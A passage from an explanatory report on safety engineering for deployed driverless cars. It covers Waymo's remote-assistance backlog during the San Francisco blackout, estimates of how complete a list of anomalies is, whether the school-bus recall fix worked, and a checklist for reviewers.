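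Harder repairs therefore require the team to reopen the design. Dietterich recommends keeping the design process "on standby". In practice, the hazard analysis, the simulators and people who understand them must still be available years after launch. He also cites the safety researcher David Woods, who holds that organisations must practise communicating and adapting because surprises often don't appear in the standard sensors and channels. A redesign takes time, so the team may have to restrict operation first, as Waymo did on the day of its flooded-road incident.

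### The San Francisco blackout

A response that works for one alarm can fail when hundreds arrive together. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

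Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It reported no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests rose far above the usual number, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the eleven hours, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all at dark signals. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

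*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. The agency warns that its records weren't designed to measure these effects on the city and probably undercount them.

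Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo later attributed the delays to the number of requests. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Dark signals were already known and had a planned response, so a better novelty detector would have added little. The blackout changed how many cars met dark signals at the same time. Waymo had set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The blackout counts as an unanticipated hazard if Waymo's analysis didn't include a large outage, which is unclear from its public accounts. It was certainly foreseeable, though. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told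 Axios that it was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time.

### Spare capacity for alarms with a common cause

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can build up. A company has 800 cars, and each asks for help once every two hours on average, for a total of 400 requests an hour. Ten remote workers each take a minute per request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. If the cars ask independently, the hourly total has a standard deviation of about 20. The workers' capacity is then ten standard deviations above the average number of requests, so ten workers seem more than enough.

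Then the power fails, and each moving car sends 1.5 requests an hour. Requests first arrive at 1,200 an hour, twice as fast as the workers can answer them. A waiting car sends no new requests, so with W cars waiting, requests arrive at 1.5 × (800 − W) an hour. The queue stops growing when this rate falls to the 600 an hour that the workers can answer, at W = 400.

| Time since the power failed | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
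|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90 | 9 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 210 | 21 minutes |
| 1 hour | 310 | 31 minutes |
| Many hours | 400 | 40 minutes |

The queue levels off only because half the fleet has stopped. If the power returns after an hour, the backlog takes about 70 more minutes to clear, because the moving cars still send ordinary requests. If the company instead notices the surge after ten minutes and parks all the moving cars, the workers can clear the queue in nine minutes.

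To keep up during the outage, the company would need more than 20 workers, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. It could also reduce the number of requests. If one person could confirm the outage for a whole district, and the cars then sent a third as many requests, the load would fall back to 400 an hour. Waymo has since made similar changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly rise, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that the cars send fewer requests. But with fewer confirmations, people have fewer chances to catch a car's mistake, so the company should check whether errors at dead signals increase.

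The order in which workers answer requests also matters. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car at the back of a jam can't act on an answer until the cars ahead move. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of workers alone. The best protection may be a car that can wait safely. A car that pulls over before asking for help does much less harm during a 30-minute wait than one that stops in a junction.

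For each entry in the record of likely unknowns, the team should estimate how many systems the unknown could affect at once, and test the response with that many affected. SFMTA asked regulators to require emergency plans that fit the size of each company's fleet, and exercises to test those plans. The plans need regular updates because fleets grow.

### Judging whether the list is complete enough

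Once a system has been in use for a while, its log of anomalies can help show how much is missing from the list. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next anomaly will be of a kind nobody has logged before:

chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of anomalies logged).

If a log contains 2,000 anomalies and 60 kinds appear in it only once, the estimated chance that the next anomaly will be of a new kind is 60/2,000, or 3%. This is because each of those 60 entries would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999. If another 30 kinds appear exactly twice, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way.

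The estimate assumes that the next anomaly comes from the same mix as those in the log. A log from summers in Phoenix is little help in predicting failures during winter in a snowy city, and a software update can also produce new kinds of failure. A team can check this assumption by making the estimate from older entries and comparing it with later ones. If the first 1,000 entries include 45 kinds of anomaly that appear only once, the next 100 should include at most four or five new kinds. If they include 15, conditions have probably changed.

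Anomalies with a common cause also distort the figure. If 1,000 of the 2,000 entries came from one blackout, counting them as one entry leaves 1,001 in the log and doubles the estimate to about 6%.

Coarse categories can make the list look complete when it isn't. If engineers file everything under "object", "weather" or "fault", no category will have just one entry, and the estimate will be zero even in a week when the cars meet three new things. If every anomaly instead gets its own detailed description, every category will have just one entry and the estimate will be 100%. A sensible rule is to put two anomalies in the same category only if they need the same response and the same repair. The team should set this rule before it calculates the estimate, since it could otherwise merge categories until the number looks good.

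A new kind of litter matters less than a new way to hit a pedestrian, so no single percentage makes a list complete enough. A team can apply the same formula to dangerous kinds alone. If 6 of the 60 kinds seen once could have injured someone, the chance that the next anomaly is both new and dangerous is about 0.3%, though with so few cases the true figure could easily be half or double that. At 40 anomalies a week, that is one new dangerous kind about every eight weeks. The list is complete enough if the default response for unlisted unknowns would keep the harm from these new kinds within the acceptable risk.

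The estimate also leaves out kinds of unknowns that never enter the log, so the team still needs to inspect accepted inputs and collect reports from outside.

### Checking that a repair worked

A repair can fail, or fix only one cause of a problem. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known incident |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
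| 30 October 2025 | Waymo decides to deploy an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected systems |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall report |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a school bus after a remote worker's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query to assess the fix |

The recall report filed with NHTSA traces the fault to a software update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The feature had caused no such trouble before, so a team should repeat the tests for earlier hazards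 after every release, including those for parts the release didn't change.

The fix took 56 days from the first known incident to full deployment, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from that period. An interim restriction might have prevented some of them. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off times. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to.

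The January incident had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix changed the priority the software gave to staying out of other vehicles' way, so it couldn't have corrected the worker's mistake. To catch failures like this, a team should monitor the harmful event itself, here any passing of a stopped school bus, as well as the fault it repaired. It should also measure how often its remote workers give wrong answers.

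International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. From its reading of the agency's document, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but that the agency keeps the total confidential.

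A fix can reduce the rate of incidents even when most of them come after it, because the period after it may be much longer than the period before. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before a fix and 15 in the ten months after it. Then 60% came after the fix, although the rate fell from 5 a month to 1.5. Without the real counts, outsiders can't make this comparison for Waymo. Monthly rates can also mislead, since fleets grow and schools close for the summer, so the best measure is incidents per stopped school bus encountered.

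Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it. Demonstrating a large improvement also takes many encounters. If the cars had failed at one stopped bus in 1,000 before a fix, it would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is below one in 10,000. A team should calculate this number before deploying a repair, and keep any interim restriction until tests and limited use provide enough evidence to lift it.

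### A checklist for a reviewer

- Does every entry on the list have an immediate response, and is that response safe if the alarm is false or if human help is slow to arrive?
- Has the team estimated how many systems each unknown could affect at once, and tested the response at that load?
- Before correcting for a shift, did the team use labelled data or knowledge of the cause to establish which kind it was?
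- Who can restrict operation on the day a new hazard appears, and who can reopen the design?
- Does the log count events instead of repeated alarms, with categories based on the response and repair they need?
- Did the last estimate of the chance of a new kind match what the team found afterwards?
- Does someone regularly inspect accepted inputs and reports from the public?
- For each repair, has the team measured the harmful event per encounter before and after?
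- After each software release, does the team repeat the tests for hazards it has already repaired?
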